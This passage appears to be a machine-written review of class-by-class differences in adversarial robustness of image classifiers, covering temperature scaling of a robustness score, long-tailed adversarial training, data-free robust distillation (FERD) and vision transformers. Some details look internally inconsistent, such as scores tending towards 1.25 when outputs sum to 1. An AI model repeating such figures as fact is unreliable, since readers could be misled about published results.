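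Shah and colleagues present g(x) as a proven lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to alter the prediction, but this can't hold in general for the network itself. They also divide the raw outputs by a temperature, chosen so that the models' scores best match their ranking by clean accuracy. Changing the temperature never changes which class comes first, so it can't change how far a picture is from the boundary, but it changes the scores a great deal. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 1 to 2.7 increased one model's average score from 0.09 to 0.24 and reduced another's from 0.53 to 0.33. For the ImageNet models, whose scaled outputs add up to 1, a low enough temperature pushes the score of every correctly classified picture towards 1.25, even one right beside the boundary. The score is better read as a measure of how confidently a network classifies unaltered pictures, so the low scores for cats partly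 reflect networks' lower confidence on clean pictures of cats.

The sample for each ImageNet class is also small, at 50 pictures in each of 1,000 classes. By the paper's formula, a class score is accurate to within 0.41 with that sample, compared with 0.07 on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence for all classes at once.

In three of the five models, the weakest ImageNet class is n04525038, which the paper calls "viaduct", although the code stands for velvet in ImageNet. In another model it is "maillot", a swimsuit class that has a nearly identical second class in ImageNet. This fits the finding that a class is hard when it has close neighbours.

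The models in this comparison date from about 2019 to 2021. The leading robust classifiers now rely on large numbers of training images from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) improves robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by also aligning the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model. There seem to be no published class-by-class results for these newer classifiers.

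The closest direct evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-10 with a million generated images. Its weakest class still had a robust accuracy of only 33.8%, below the class average for an ordinary ResNet-18, and their spectral penalty still helped.

Two other recent papers address class differences with other methods. Mou and colleagues (2025) identify hard examples and augment them. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) links margin regularisation to smaller differences between classes, but its margins come from generalisation theory and are not perturbation sizes.

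### When a class is weak because it is rare

In a long-tailed dataset, a few classes have most of the pictures and many "tail" classes have few. A variant of the one-feature example shows how a rare class differs from one that is hard to recognise. The two classes have centres at 1.5 and −1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the class at −1.5 is ten times as common.

| Training | Boundary | Error under attack of 0.5, rare class (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, common class (%) |
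|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.77 | 40.8 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial, margin of 0.5 for both | 1.15 | 56.0 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial, margins of 1 (rare) and 0 (common) | 0.65 | 36.4 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial, margin of 0.5, rare class weighted ten times | 0.00 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

In the model of Hu and colleagues, adversarial training makes the rare class easier to attack than normal training does, because the classifier relies more on class frequency. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) also reports that tail classes are less robust after adversarial training than after normal training. This can't happen under the usual attack on CIFAR-10, where a normally trained network already has no robustness, so the result must depend on a weaker attack or a simplified setting.

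A loss weight that cancels the imbalance removes the whole difference in this example, but even the best pair of margins leaves the rare class with an error of about 36%, because a larger margin also brings the classes closer together. Margins can fully offset an imbalance of at most about three to one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless build their method, RobustLT, on adjusting perturbations during training, because they argue that perturbations can address vulnerability to attack and class imbalance at the same time. Besides the imbalance, they identify unstable changes in the distribution of attacked examples as a weakness of existing adversarial training on such data. They report consistent gains in robustness and in balance between classes, and their method can be added to existing ones. In their model, the network can favour some features over others, so the limit in the one-feature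 example need not apply.

Other recent methods change different settings. The self-distillation method first trains a copy of the network adversarially on a balanced dataset. This copy, which is more robust on tail classes than a network trained on the full data, then serves as a teacher. *TAET* (2025) splits training into two stages and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss in the first, to save time and limit robust overfitting.

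*TAET* also shows that some classes in a dataset can be weak because they are rare, and others because they resemble another class. It examines an earlier method that corrects for class frequency by adding the logarithm of each class's frequency to its raw score during training. With that method, the weak classes were 7, 8 and 9, which are the rarest, and class 3, which is not one of the rare classes. If the classes are numbered as in CIFAR-10, classes 7, 8 and 9 are horse, ship and truck, which are easy when all classes are equally common, and class 3 is cat. Correcting for frequency alone is unlikely to help cats, which are hard to classify because they resemble dogs.

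*Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that addresses both causes. The method regularly measures which classes the network mistakes for which others under attack. It uses these errors to set a loss weight and a robustness coefficient for each class, and to correct the margins at the boundaries where most of the damage occurs. Zhao, Min and colleagues report consistent gains over existing methods, and their ablations support each component. Like DAFA, the method uses confusions between particular classes, but it updates them throughout training.

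### Small models that learn from robust ones

Fair-ARD, introduced by Yue and colleagues in 2023, applies class-specific loss weights when distilling from a robust teacher. According to Zhao and colleagues, who developed Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation, Fair-ARD weights classes by their vulnerability, so the student's errors on weak classes count for more.

When the teacher's training pictures are unavailable, a generator network can produce substitutes that the teacher classifies confidently. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *FERD*, examined students trained with five such methods, most of which had to be adapted for robustness. All five generate equal numbers of pictures for each class. The students were weak on the same classes as the teacher, a WRN-34-10, and had larger gaps between classes than the teacher did.

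FERD, their own method, changes how many pictures the generator makes of each class. It attacks the generated pictures and measures how far the teacher's highest wrong score exceeds the correct one:

$$D_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\Big(\max_{j\ne c} z_j(x_i')-z_c(x_i')\Big),\qquad p_c=\frac{\exp(D_c)}{\sum_k \exp(D_k)}$$

Here x′ᵢ is an attacked picture, z_j is the teacher's score for class j, N_c is the number of pictures of class c, and p_c is the share of new pictures in class c. The fourth class, which was the least robust, received 31% of the pictures instead of 10%.

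Two further changes target the classes that attacks push predictions towards. One penalises the generator when the easily disturbed features of its images are associated with only a few classes. The other alters the training attack so that the model's wrong predictions spread over all classes, much like the equal-probability terms in Balance Adversarial Training.

The next table compares FERD with DFHL, the best earlier data-free method on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

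| Student | Method | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DFHL | 36.4 | 18.5 |
| ResNet-18 | FERD | 39.3 | 19.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | DFHL | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | FERD | 38.0 | 20.1 |

Under AutoAttack, Li and colleagues' worst-class gain is 6.4 points on the MobileNet-V2 and only 1.1 on the ResNet-18. The 15.1-point gain they emphasise on the MobileNet-V2 comes from a weak one-step attack. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes rose from 1.7% to 4.4% with a ResNet-18.

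The class shares appear to matter most. Removing them lowered the ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy under PGD from 38.6% to 34.6% and slightly lowered its average robust accuracy. Removing both of the other changes lowered worst-class accuracy to 36.2%. However, the full method's worst-class accuracy is only 19.6% under AutoAttack, so PGD greatly overstates these students' robustness, and the changes' relative contributions may differ under a stronger attack.

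Training on real images still makes a large difference. With real images, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation brought a ResNet-18, also distilled from a WRN-34-10 teacher, to 31.0% on the worst class.

### Vision transformers and image-text models

The experiments above with class-specific margins or regularisation all used convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. None used a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates every patch to every other, or an image-text model, which matches pictures to written descriptions. They therefore don't show whether hard classes in such models need larger or smaller margins.

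The same methods can be applied to vision transformers, because loss weights, margins and β act on the loss and the attack, whatever the network's architecture. A transformer trained on CIFAR-10 would probably have much the same hard classes, since cats and dogs would still look alike. But the size of the gap and the best setting for each class could differ.

Image-text models usually learn from captions, and the user supplies the labels afterwards, so training has no fixed list of classes to which margins could be assigned. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, cat was the weakest class when the other classes were animals and the strongest when they were vehicles. If image-text models behave in the same way, the weakest class will change with the user's list of labels, and settings fixed during training can't be tailored to it.
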